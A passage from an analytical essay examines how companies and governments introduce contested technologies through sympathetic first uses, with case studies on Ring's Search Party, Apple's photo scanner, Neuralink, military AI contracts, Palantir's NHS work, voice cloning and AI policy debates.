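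Outsiders rarely see enough documents to tell whether an operator is restrained or expansive, and finding no plan for contested uses is only weak evidence of restraint. Suppose a search of the available records would find such a plan for 40% of expansive operators and 5% of restrained ones. Starting from the 53% chance of restraint above, finding a plan would lower that chance to 12%, and finding none would raise it only to 64%.

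### Ring's search for lost dogs

Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, announced a feature called Search Party in September 2025. The Zebra's *Ring Launches “Search Party” to Help Reunite Lost Dogs With Their Families* (2025) reported that it would start reaching outdoor cameras in November, though some later accounts date the launch to October.

When someone reports a lost dog in Ring's app, software looks for a similar dog in footage from nearby cameras. If it finds a possible match, it alerts the camera's owner, who can share the clip or ignore the alert. The search ends after a few hours unless someone renews it, according to GeekWire. Ring turned the feature on by default.

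In early October Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, sent all employees an email describing Search Party as "first for finding dogs". 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand ‘Search Party’ Surveillance Beyond Dogs* revealed the email in February 2026. Engadget's *Ring could be planning to expand Search Party feature beyond dogs* quotes a longer extract, in which Siminoff said he expected the foundation Ring had created with Search Party to become one of the company's most important technologies. He also wrote that he could now see a future in which "we are able to zero out crime in neighborhoods".

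The email is good evidence that Siminoff saw the dog search as a step towards fighting crime. It is weaker evidence that he chose dogs to make the next step acceptable, because "first" doesn't explain why dogs came first. He also wrote the email after Ring had announced the feature, though only weeks after, so it does not prove that he had the larger plan when the company chose dogs.

In TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'*, a Ring spokesperson said that Siminoff had been speaking broadly about the long-term potential of several features working together, and that he writes such emails knowing outsiders may see them. That makes a secret plot less likely, but the emails may also be less candid than private notes.

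Ring had ordinary reasons to start with dogs. Amazon says that people posted more than a million reports of lost or found pets in Ring's app in one year, so there was clearly demand. Siminoff told GeekWire that Ring could not have built the feature at a reasonable cost even two years earlier. Mistakes are also less serious with dogs than with people, whom the police might question after a false match. The feature is free, but it could help sell cameras.

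The public record does not show which other first uses Ring considered, but it does show that Ring enrolled owners differently in Search Party and in its facial recognition feature, Familiar Faces. Familiar Faces lets an owner label up to 50 people and receive an alert when one of them appears. Owners have to turn it on themselves, according to GB News' *Your Ring doorbell just unlocked a clever upgrade*. Search Party was on by default, and turning it off took six steps by the count of US congressman Krishnamoorthi (2026).

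The sympathetic purpose may have made Ring more comfortable enrolling cameras without asking their owners. But a search for lost dogs works badly if few cameras take part, so Ring could also have had an innocent reason for the default.

Ring's main reply to its critics is that Search Party "does not process human biometrics or track people". This claim is about the current feature, and the leaked email does not contradict it. Unlike the Delhi police's software, software built to recognise dogs cannot find a person just because someone loads a different photograph. Ring would need to add another recognition system, but it could reuse the participating cameras, the alerts and the method of sharing clips. The Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out that Ring already had face recognition in Familiar Faces and could combine it with Search Party.

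Ring had been open about its interest in crime. In Amazon's *Starting today, the popular Ring Video Doorbell has an everyday low price* (2018), a press release marking its purchase of Ring, Siminoff said that reducing crime was "at the core of everything we do". WBUR (2025) reported that Ring launched Community Requests, a tool that lets police ask camera owners for footage, in the same month that it announced Search Party. But the publicity for Search Party was about families and their dogs. Customers could have known about Ring's mission to reduce crime, but Ring did not tell them that its founder saw Search Party as the foundation for that mission.

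### The Super Bowl advertisement and what followed

On 8 February 2026 Ring ran an $8 million, 30-second Super Bowl ad for Search Party that showed cameras across a neighbourhood searching for a lost dog. Many viewers immediately imagined the same cameras searching for a person. In 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet*, the privacy researcher Chris Gilliard called the campaign a clumsy attempt to put a "cuddly face" on networked surveillance.

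*The "Search Party" Backfire* (Stromberg, 2026) cites figures showing that nearly half of social media conversations about Ring in the following week were negative and 14% were positive. Some people posted videos of themselves destroying their cameras. People who post about a company are not a random sample, so these figures do not measure how most Americans felt. But they do show that a very appealing first use can draw attention to the later uses people fear.

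Siminoff was surprised by the criticism. In pogueman's *The Ring Super Bowl Ad*, he told the journalist David Pogue that Ring had emailed tens of millions of customers about Search Party without any pushback, though GeekWire reports that the feature raised some privacy concerns at launch. Siminoff thought many critics misunderstood how it worked and that people were already scared of AI. Pogue adds that aggressive immigration raids had made Americans more worried about surveillance. If so, the same ad might have drawn less criticism a few years earlier.

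Four days after the Super Bowl, Ring cancelled a planned integration with Flock Safety, a company that sells licence plate readers to police. The integration would have helped handle footage that camera owners chose to share through Community Requests. It was separate from Search Party and had never launched, according to Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026). Ring said the work would have taken more time and resources than expected. The timing suggests the backlash also played a part, but neither company said so.

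Krishnamoorthi wrote to Siminoff on 26 February asking for documents about the use or potential use of Search Party to identify people, including to fight crime. Such documents could show why Ring started with dogs.

Ring has not given up on wider uses. AARP reports that Ring plans to add a search for cats. Siminoff told Pogue that he had toyed with a similar search for missing children and people with dementia, but that Ring was "not at all actively working on it" and would first have to consider the unintended consequences. A search for missing people would be as sympathetic as the one for dogs, but it would require software that can find people. In March, Siminoff argued that more home cameras might already have solved the kidnapping of Nancy Guthrie (Gioino and Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Ring CEO Jamie Siminoff believes if people had more cameras*).

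Ring's facial recognition feature, Familiar Faces, reached Britain in 2026 and has continued to draw objections. In June a Virginia man sued Amazon, alleging that the feature collects and stores people's data without their consent (Miller, 2026, *Amazon sued over Ring facial recognition technology*). Ring also planned to bring the dog search to Britain in October (Wilmot, 2026, *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates*).

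Ring has also accepted a technical limit on its access to customers' video. In August Amazon announced a new default encryption, which Ring would introduce in stages from September. According to Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), each camera encrypts its video with keys that change every five minutes. Ring keeps a copy of the keys for 24 hours and can use them only for features that are active on the customer's account. It then deletes them and can process older video only if the customer's app supplies the keys again.

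Ring's new encryption system may reduce what the company can give the police, as the headline of Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police* suggests. The campaign group Fight for the Future (*Ring = ICE*) called the change a victory, but warned that police could still request footage during the 24-hour window. It wants Ring to default to end-to-end encryption, under which the company never holds the keys.

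Twenty-four hours of footage may be enough for a search, because people usually want to find a lost dog or a fleeing suspect quickly. The protection also depends on which features Ring turns on by default. Still, an operator that intended to search everyone's old footage would have a good reason not to build this system, so the system is better evidence of restraint than the choice of lost dogs as the first application.

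Ring's policies have also changed with its leadership. GeekWire reported that Ring stopped letting police request videos through its Neighbors app in 2024, while Siminoff was away from the company. He revived police partnerships after returning in 2025. So even a sincere promise from today's managers is limited evidence of what Ring will do under their successors.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

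Ring's critics worried mostly about what the company wanted to do, while Apple's critics worried more about what governments might force it to do.

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. The phone would convert each photo into a short code called a hash and compare it with the hashes of known abuse images. The hash was designed to stay the same if someone resized the picture. Apple could examine the matches only after an account had about 30. A person would then check the images, and Apple would report confirmed cases to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

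Apple's purpose, finding child pornography, was as sympathetic as any in this history, and some evidence suggests it was sincere. Messages disclosed in a lawsuit show that a senior Apple anti-fraud employee privately told a colleague in 2020 that Apple was the "greatest platform for distributing child porn". No comparable document suggests that Apple wanted to look for anything else.

But the phone could not have determined what a hash depicted, so a government that could add to the list could have used it to find banned political images. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha, Princeton researchers who had built a similar system, warned in *The Washington Post* that others could easily repurpose it for surveillance and censorship. Apple replied that it would refuse government demands to add such images and would use only hashes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions.

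More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to drop the plan. Apple paused it in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had abandoned it.

Apple gave a fuller explanation in August 2023, after the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, pressed it to reconsider. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves. He also warned of "a slippery slope of unintended consequences", because searching for one type of content could create demand to search other content and encrypted messages. Two years earlier, Apple had insisted it could resist this kind of pressure.

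Apple was right to expect government pressure over its photo scanner. Technology companies had used hash matching against child abuse images for years before Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed in 2016 to share hashes of terrorist propaganda. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users in response. Neither event proves that a government would have taken over the scanner.

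Child-protection groups think Apple gave too much weight to possible misuse of the scanner and too little to child abuse that was already happening. The images record real crimes, and their circulation continues to harm the victims. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports of suspected abuse material to the national center, compared with about 1.5 million from Google and more than 30 million from Meta. Those totals include many duplicates, and Meta's services make it easier to share images with strangers, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Apple was not scanning stored photos, and the other companies were looking for abuse material much more actively.

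In December 2024 a woman sued Apple for not introducing the scanner, seeking to represent thousands of victims. Images of her abuse had circulated for years. Apple's withdrawal of the scanner prevented its possible misuse, but also gave up a real chance to find abusers and remove images. Whether it was the right decision depends largely on how likely governments were to succeed in changing the list of images the scanner would search for, and nobody can estimate that with much confidence.

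Evidence of an operator's good motives is most useful when the operator will remain free to act on them. Apple would have done fairly well on most tests of intent, but its motives would have offered little protection if a government had later forced it to search for something else.

### Brain implants

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, openly described in advance its plan to start with medical uses and later expand to people without disabilities. In 2017 Musk told the writer Tim Urban that he hoped to have a product for severe brain injuries in about four years, and that people without disabilities might be able to use an implant in eight to ten. The company's stated mission is to help people with unmet medical needs today and "unlock human potential tomorrow".

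Neuralink's first human patient was Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders and received his implant in January 2024. It let him move a computer cursor by thinking, and he used it to play chess and video games.

Ordinary caution is enough to explain why Neuralink started with paralysis. Surgeons have to open the skull, and few regulators would allow that risk so a healthy person could type faster. BrainGate, an academic research programme, had been testing implants in paralysed people since 2004 without any comparable plan to sell them to healthy consumers. In the Bayesian example, this means q is close to 100%, so the choice of patients is almost no evidence of an operator's ambitions.

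Engineers did learn about the technology from Arbaugh's implant. In the weeks after surgery, most of its thin threads pulled back from his brain, and he lost some control of the cursor. Neuralink largely restored it by changing the software, and adjusted the surgery for the next patient. But nobody could learn from this whether healthy people will one day feel pressure to get implants.

The public seems to distinguish between implants that treat paralysis and implants that improve thinking. In a Pew survey from November 2021, 77% of Americans favoured implants to help paralysed people move. Only 13% thought widespread use of implants to improve thinking would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad. The survey came before Arbaugh's operation, so it cannot show whether his story has changed anyone's mind. It does suggest that Neuralink would still have to persuade many people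 to accept implants for enhancement.

### When it is fair to plan a sequence

Starting with a popular use and hoping to expand is not dishonest. Nearly every company wants to make a good first impression, and people can judge each proposal when it arrives. A sequence of uses is easiest to defend when the first would be worth having even if the others never followed. Arbaugh, for example, could value his implant whatever he thought of Musk's plans for healthy people.

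Search Party's early benefits were much smaller. It found 99 dogs in its first 90 days, while about ten million pets go missing in the United States each year, according to Engadget's *Here's how to disable Ring's creepy Search Party feature*. Many of their owners had presumably never heard of it, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it works. But if much of its value to Ring lay in future crime-fighting, customers had good reason to want to know that.

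A sequence of applications misleads people when they agree to the first because of a limit that the operator already expects to remove. Suppose a Ring owner leaves Search Party on because it looks only for dogs. If Ring later added a search for people as a separate feature that was off by default, the owner would lose little by having agreed to the dog search. If Ring instead extended the existing setting to people, it would be relying on consent that the owner gave only for the dog search.

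A fair standard is for operators to disclose a later use if it influenced the decision to launch, for example because it appeared in the budget or the pitch to investors. They cannot reasonably disclose every use they can imagine, and a long list of remote possibilities would not help anyone decide. If the future that Siminoff described in his email to staff was part of the reason for building Search Party, Ring should have told its customers about it too, even if he knew the email might leak.

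Disclosure to customers still leaves out other people whom a later use may affect. Ring says the camera owner always decides whether to share a clip, but a person walking past has no say. Similarly, a paralysed volunteer can accept the risks of brain surgery, but can't consent for office workers whose employers might someday prefer staff with implants.

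## The order in which AI uses have been introduced

Unlike a gene therapy, a general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, so one release makes many uses possible at once. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people could immediately ask it about a rash, have it write a school essay or get help with a phishing email. OpenAI had no practical way to introduce those uses one at a time.

Developers can still choose who gets access, what the model refuses to do and which uses they advertise. The advertised uses need not reflect the other two choices. OpenAI's 2026 announcement of wider access for American public servants highlights how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the company's tools to speed up reviews of public-health research. But the offer covers about 23 million people, most of whom do not work in public health.

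For a general-purpose model, the sympathetic first application is often the use that the developer publicises first or gives as its reason for relaxing a restriction. Other people may already be using the model for something else.

### Disaster relief before combat

The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces. Its first two projects predicted when helicopter parts would fail and analysed the spread of wildfires for disaster responders, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD’s New AI Center Ramps Up*.

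In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, the centre's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (2019), explained the choice to a Senate subcommittee. He wanted "early, demonstrable wins" and a library of tools that later projects could reuse. The helicopters came with enough data to train algorithms. Besides these ordinary reasons, he praised disaster relief as an "inspiring, societally-beneficial, life-saving mission" that would bring in companies, universities and aid organisations.

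A sympathetic first use may have mattered more for recruiting partners than for persuading the public. Shanahan had previously run Project Maven, which used AI to spot objects in drone video. Breaking Defense reported in 2019 that Google, Maven's original contractor, had pulled out after an employee revolt. Engineers who would not work on finding targets might still help firefighters. Shanahan did not give this as his reason for choosing disaster relief, though he plainly needed the industry's help.

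Maven also complicates the claim that the Pentagon started with disaster relief. Troops received Maven's first version in December 2017, before JAIC existed, and JAIC later reused Maven's tools in responding to wildfires and hurricanes. The technology therefore moved from a contested use to a sympathetic one before JAIC turned to combat.

Shanahan was open about that next step, telling the senators in March 2019 that a project for 2020 would be much more concerned with operations against rival powers. By August it was called "AI for maneuver and fires", and he expected it to be the centre's biggest project of 2020. Its planned applications included developing targets and shortening the time between detecting a target and firing at it. Inside Defense called it JAIC's first publicly acknowledged move into direct warfighting, after "more benign uses". In May 2020 the centre gave Booz Allen Hamilton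 an $800 million task order for this kind of work.

FedScoop's *Military's AI hub is ready to think about war* called the first projects "more public-friendly", and Breaking Defense wrote of a "soft-launch strategy". Both phrases are the reporters' own. Shanahan said everyone had advised him to start small and build credibility. According to ExecutiveGov's *Nand Mulchandani on JAIC's Joint Warfighting Mission Initiative*, JAIC's technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, later recalled that the early algorithms "were not that hard", but that joint warfighting was the hardest problem the Pentagon could have given JAIC.

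The testimony is good evidence that Shanahan wanted to win over colleagues and partners, but it does not mention making the public more tolerant of military AI. Most Americans had probably never heard of JAIC. Its lower-risk projects had not fully reassured allied governments. In 2020 Shanahan said that some NATO members suspected the American work was too focused on lethal weapons, though he also said that allies were interested in the lower-risk uses.

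### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The revised policies still banned developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned the military, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported.

OpenAI said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. In a statement quoted by Army Technology, it said it had been unclear whether its old policy allowed such "beneficial use cases". DailyAI's *OpenAI says its AI can now be used in military applications* (2024) adds that OpenAI was working on ways to prevent suicide among veterans.

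Few people would object to either project. OpenAI could have allowed both with a narrow exception, but it removed the general ban instead. That December it announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril to improve defences against hostile drones.

In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the two parties described it differently. OpenAI (2025) gave three examples of the work: improving how service members and their families get health care, making it easier to look at programme data, and supporting cyber defence. The Pentagon's announcement, quoted by The Washington Times, said the work would cover "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

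Both descriptions could be accurate, because one contract can cover medical administration and combat. But someone who read only OpenAI's description would not have learned about the combat uses. The difference between the descriptions is better evidence that OpenAI chose sympathetic examples for its publicity than that the military used the models for health care first.

MeriTalk reported that Anthropic, Google and xAI received contracts with the same ceiling in July. The Intercept later sued for and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

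OpenAI expanded to classified networks in February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI keeps the models in the cloud, where it can run its own safeguards. It argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device itself.

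The contract permits "all lawful purposes" but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, so the protection depends heavily on Pentagon policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, and that later changes would not loosen this restriction.

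The Pentagon seems to have wanted fewer restrictions. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one version of the contract asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the clause in a draft and that OpenAI never agreed to it.

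By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their technology on classified networks for any "lawful operational use". In August it also approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

Google had started with a contested use, Project Maven. After employees protested, the company promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025, citing global competition over AI, and signed its Pentagon contract five months later.

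Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved into intelligence work early. In June 2024 it announced exceptions to its usage policy for some government agencies. The uses it gave as examples were sympathetic too, including fighting human trafficking and giving diplomats early warning of military action. According to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with "various military operations" in 2024. By February 2026 Claude was the only large language model authorised for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Fortune (2026).

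Anthropic supported intelligence analysis, cyber operations and operational planning, but not mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (PPC Land). The Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses". The disagreement began in autumn 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models*, 2026), and Anthropic publicly refused in February 2026 (Ford, *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*, 2026).

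The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and declared the company a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge called the ban "illegal and baseless". A month later, in a separate case, an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

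Anthropic lost a valuable customer by turning down the Pentagon, which makes the refusal stronger evidence of restraint than its choice of first uses. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he was "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons" but that AI was not yet reliable enough, according to Fortune (2026). On that view, a good operating record could one day justify a use that Anthropic now rejects. Amodei also said that Congress, rather than a private company, should ultimately set the limits.

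OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began military work in different ways, but by July 2025 all three had similar military contracts. Money, military demand and competition with China probably explain this better than the order in which each company introduced its military uses. Sympathetic examples may still have made it easier for the companies to announce military work, especially to employees.

### Palantir's £1 contract

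Palantir, an American data company, took an early investment from the CIA's venture capital arm and built its reputation on intelligence work. In March 2020 the National Health Service (NHS) in England needed to combine information about hospital beds, ventilators, staff and Covid-19 cases. Palantir provided its software, Foundry, and charged £1 for an initial period.

The British government published the contract that June, after the news site openDemocracy and the campaign group Foxglove threatened legal action. In December the NHS signed a two-year deal with Palantir, worth about £23 million, that allowed uses beyond the pandemic. openDemocracy sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to consult the public before extending Palantir's role beyond Covid-19.

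In November 2023 a group led by Palantir won a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to build the Federated Data Platform. The platform helps hospitals manage waiting lists, operating theatres and discharges, among other things.

The emergency clearly gave Palantir a way into the NHS. By the time the NHS asked for bids for the new platform, Foundry was already in use, NHS staff knew how to work with it and Palantir knew the data. This is the pathway in which an existing system makes the next use easier. However, Palantir won the largest contract in a competition, so the NHS may simply have chosen it because it liked what it had seen during the pandemic.

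Palantir's reason for charging only £1 is harder to establish. Other technology companies also offered free or cheap help in early 2020, and a company can want to be useful in an emergency while hoping for later business. In 2022 Bloomberg published a 2021 internal email, with the subject line "Buying our way in", in which Palantir's British head proposed acquiring smaller companies that already worked with the NHS, partly to reduce political resistance. So Palantir was thinking about how to overcome opposition, but the email was about acquisitions and came a year after the £1 contract.

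Many people remained suspicious of Palantir even after its pandemic work. The doctors' union objected to its role in the new platform. In a 2023 YouGov poll for Foxglove, nearly half of the adults in England who had not already opted out of sharing their health data said they would probably do so if a private company ran the platform. (A question from a campaign group's poll may overstate how many would actually act.)

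Managing waiting lists is hardly more worrying than tracking ventilators. Much of the objection was to Palantir itself, because of its work for armies, spies and immigration authorities. The NHS contract bars Palantir from using patient data for its own purposes, but this did not reassure people who distrusted the company. As in the trade pact experiment, people seem to have carried over a judgement about who was involved, in this case from Palantir's contested work to its health work, despite its two years of service during the pandemic.

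### Cloned voices

Voice cloning software learns a voice from a recording and can then read any text aloud in it. One moving use is for people with motor neurone disease (ALS in the United States), who often lose the ability to speak. In 2018 the ALS Association and Lyrebird, a Canadian start-up, recreated the voice of Pat Quinn, who had the disease and had helped popularise the Ice Bucket Challenge.

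But Lyrebird had introduced itself a year before its work with patients, with imitations of Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. It said it wanted people to know that such fakes were possible.

ElevenLabs, the largest provider, followed a similar order. It released a public test version of its software in January 2023, and within days anonymous users had made celebrities' voices read out racist and violent text. The company then limited cloning to paying customers. It later started a programme offering free voices to people with motor neurone disease.

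OpenAI's Voice Engine is a better example of a sympathetic showcase. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the software could copy a voice from a 15-second sample. Its examples included a young patient who had lost fluent speech because of a brain tumour. Doctors recreated her voice from a video she had made for a school project. OpenAI said it would not release the software widely yet because of the risk of misuse. Even if the patient's story was meant to prepare the public for a general launch, only a small group of partners had access a year later.

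Fraudulent uses of AI voices began before any of these launches. In 2019 an insurer reported that criminals had apparently used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and obtain €220,000 from a British energy company. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a fake Joe Biden voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Within weeks, the US Federal Communications Commission confirmed that existing limits on artificial voices in automated calls also covered AI-generated voices.

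Unlike a police force that uses facial recognition openly, criminals do not need any public tolerance to commit fraud, only access to the software. Sympathy for patients could therefore affect fraud only indirectly, by making governments more reluctant to restrict the tools.

Restrictions on voice cloning need not exclude patients. Users of Apple's Personal Voice, introduced in 2023 for people at risk of losing their speech, have to read randomly chosen prompts aloud, which makes it difficult to copy someone else's voice. By contrast, Consumer Reports tested six voice cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no technical check that the speaker had consented.

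However, Apple's method cannot help someone who has already lost their voice. Such a patient needs software that accepts old recordings, and that software can also copy a stranger's voice from a video. A provider could let hospitals verify these cases individually, but that would be slower and more expensive than offering the feature to everyone.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic gave safety as its reason for the order in which it released its most capable hacking model. In April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability, it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

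The same ability can help attackers and defenders, because both start by looking for flaws. A defender who finds a flaw first can write a patch, but the patch protects only the computers that install it. If half of the vulnerable computers install a patch in the first month and half of the rest in the second, a quarter are still exposed after two months. People would have had much less than two months to install patches for flaws that defenders found in late May, so the benefit depends on how quickly defenders found the flaws and people installed the patches.

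Outside evidence gives this plan some support. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but less evidence of a practical gain in discovering them. A large jump in exploitation is a good reason to delay general release, but early access helps defenders most if the model also finds flaws they would otherwise have missed.

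Anthropic would quite possibly have chosen this order even if the public could never hear about it, because a wave of attacks using its model would have harmed its customers and exposed it to lawsuits. But announcing that a model is too capable for general release also advertises it, and favouring large organisations can be good business. The order fits the safety explanation well but does not rule out the other explanations.

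Between February and November 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes, starting with the smallest, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce disinformation. By the end, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have worked, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

Both companies eventually widened access, as they had said they might. The conditions for doing so matter to the public, because a two-month delay would not by itself make a hacking model safer. Anthropic moved from limiting who could use the model to limiting what they could do with it, which is easier to defend than relying on a delay, provided the safeguards work.

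### Cures as an argument against regulation

AI developers and investors often cite future cures when they argue about policy. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His firm later helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI.

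OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued for building more data centres by pointing to cures that AI might find. In *Abundant Intelligence* (2025), he suggested that 10 gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to work out how to cure cancer, or how to give every student personal tuition. Society would have to choose between the two if computing power was scarce, so he wanted to build enough for both.

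In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing AI far more capable than people to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will eventually die without much better medicine, so delay has a downside even if AI is dangerous. Bostrom still sees a possible case for a short pause near the end of development, when extra safety work may be most useful.

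This kind of argument depends on how many deaths advanced AI would prevent and how much a delay would lower the chance of AI killing everyone. A rough calculation can show how the two compare. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent 5% of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 3 million more deaths, or about one for every 2,700 people now alive. Counting only people now alive, and each life equally, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.04 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be about 0.4 points.

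Many people who worry about AI think a year of safety work could reduce the risk by more than that, while others consider the risk negligible, so the medical benefits alone do not settle the argument.

The calculation also assumes that regulation would delay every cure by a year, which most proposed rules would not do. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, but did not restrict medical research. New drugs also have to go through clinical trials, which usually take years and which most candidates fail. Faster AI does not remove that delay, although it might produce better candidates.

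Some critics accept that AI could bring medical benefits but deny that this requires the most powerful general systems. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people could get most of the benefits from "tool AI" built for particular jobs. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example. A 2025 public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence began by acknowledging that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity".

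Supporters reply that a general system could plan experiments and combine findings from many fields, which AlphaFold cannot. If the critics are right about how discoveries will happen, a government could restrict the most dangerous systems without losing many cures. Otherwise, the medical benefits are much harder to separate from the dangers, and the benefit to patients becomes an argument for permitting the whole model.

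People who promise cures from AI do not always oppose regulating it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. The following year he publicly opposed a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for a decade.

### What people think as AI spreads

If medical uses are unusually sympathetic, people should be more willing to let AI develop medicines than to let it do other things. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 Americans on whether AI should play a role in various tasks.

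| Task | Share who wanted AI to play at least a small role |
|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 70% |
| Searching for fraud in government benefit claims | 70% |
| Developing new medicines | 66% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% |

Using AI in medicine was popular, but no more popular than using it to look for fraud. Many people already think catching criminals is a good cause, which is also relevant to facial recognition. But 73% wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God.

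Medicine does stand out when Americans predict the effects of AI. In an earlier Pew survey, published in April 2025, 44% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years. Only 24% expected a positive effect on schools, and 23% on how people do their jobs.

Meanwhile, general opinion of AI has become more negative. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025, so most of the rise came around the time ChatGPT appeared. Quinnipiac University found that 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in April 2025, and 55% did in March 2026. In an NBC News poll the same month, 26% of voters had a positive view of AI and 46% had a negative one.

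Americans did not become more favourable to AI overall during these years, even though more of them were using it and many had heard that it would help to cure diseases. These trends don't rule out an effect from medical examples, because opinion might have fallen further without them. People also had new reasons to worry, especially about jobs. The questions were about AI in general, so acceptance of particular uses could have risen at the same time.

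### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures proposing various restrictions on construction in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

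These results do not necessarily show public opposition to AI. The opponents' main complaints were about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and residents might have objected to an aluminium smelter for the same reasons. Data centres also run ordinary websites, video streaming and company software.

The places that voted were also unusual, so the results are weak evidence of opinion in the country as a whole. A measure normally reaches the ballot because a developer wants to build nearby and enough people object to organise a campaign. Towns without a planned data centre, or with one that residents welcomed, had little reason to vote.

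The votes also aren't evidence that people disbelieved the medical promise, because a voter could believe everything Altman wrote about cancer and still want the data centre built elsewhere. A town that accepts a data centre gets the noise and the demand for water, as well as some tax revenue. If AI researchers then find a cancer drug, patients in the next county can take it too.

The votes do suggest that hopes of distant medical benefits are not enough to overcome objections to a large building nearby. The Quinnipiac poll from March suggests the same. About two-thirds of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community, but only 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their lives, so at least some opponents did not expect AI itself to harm them on balance.

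## Oversight rules that keep a permission to its first use

Regulators who approve a sympathetic use rarely know what the operator will want to do next, but they can limit what the approval covers. Governments have tried at least six ways of doing this, and some limits have held for decades.

### Purpose limitation

Purpose limitation restricts a system or its data to the purposes stated when it was authorised. Under EU data protection law, organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. A new law can override this, as when the EU opened its database of asylum seekers' fingerprints to police.

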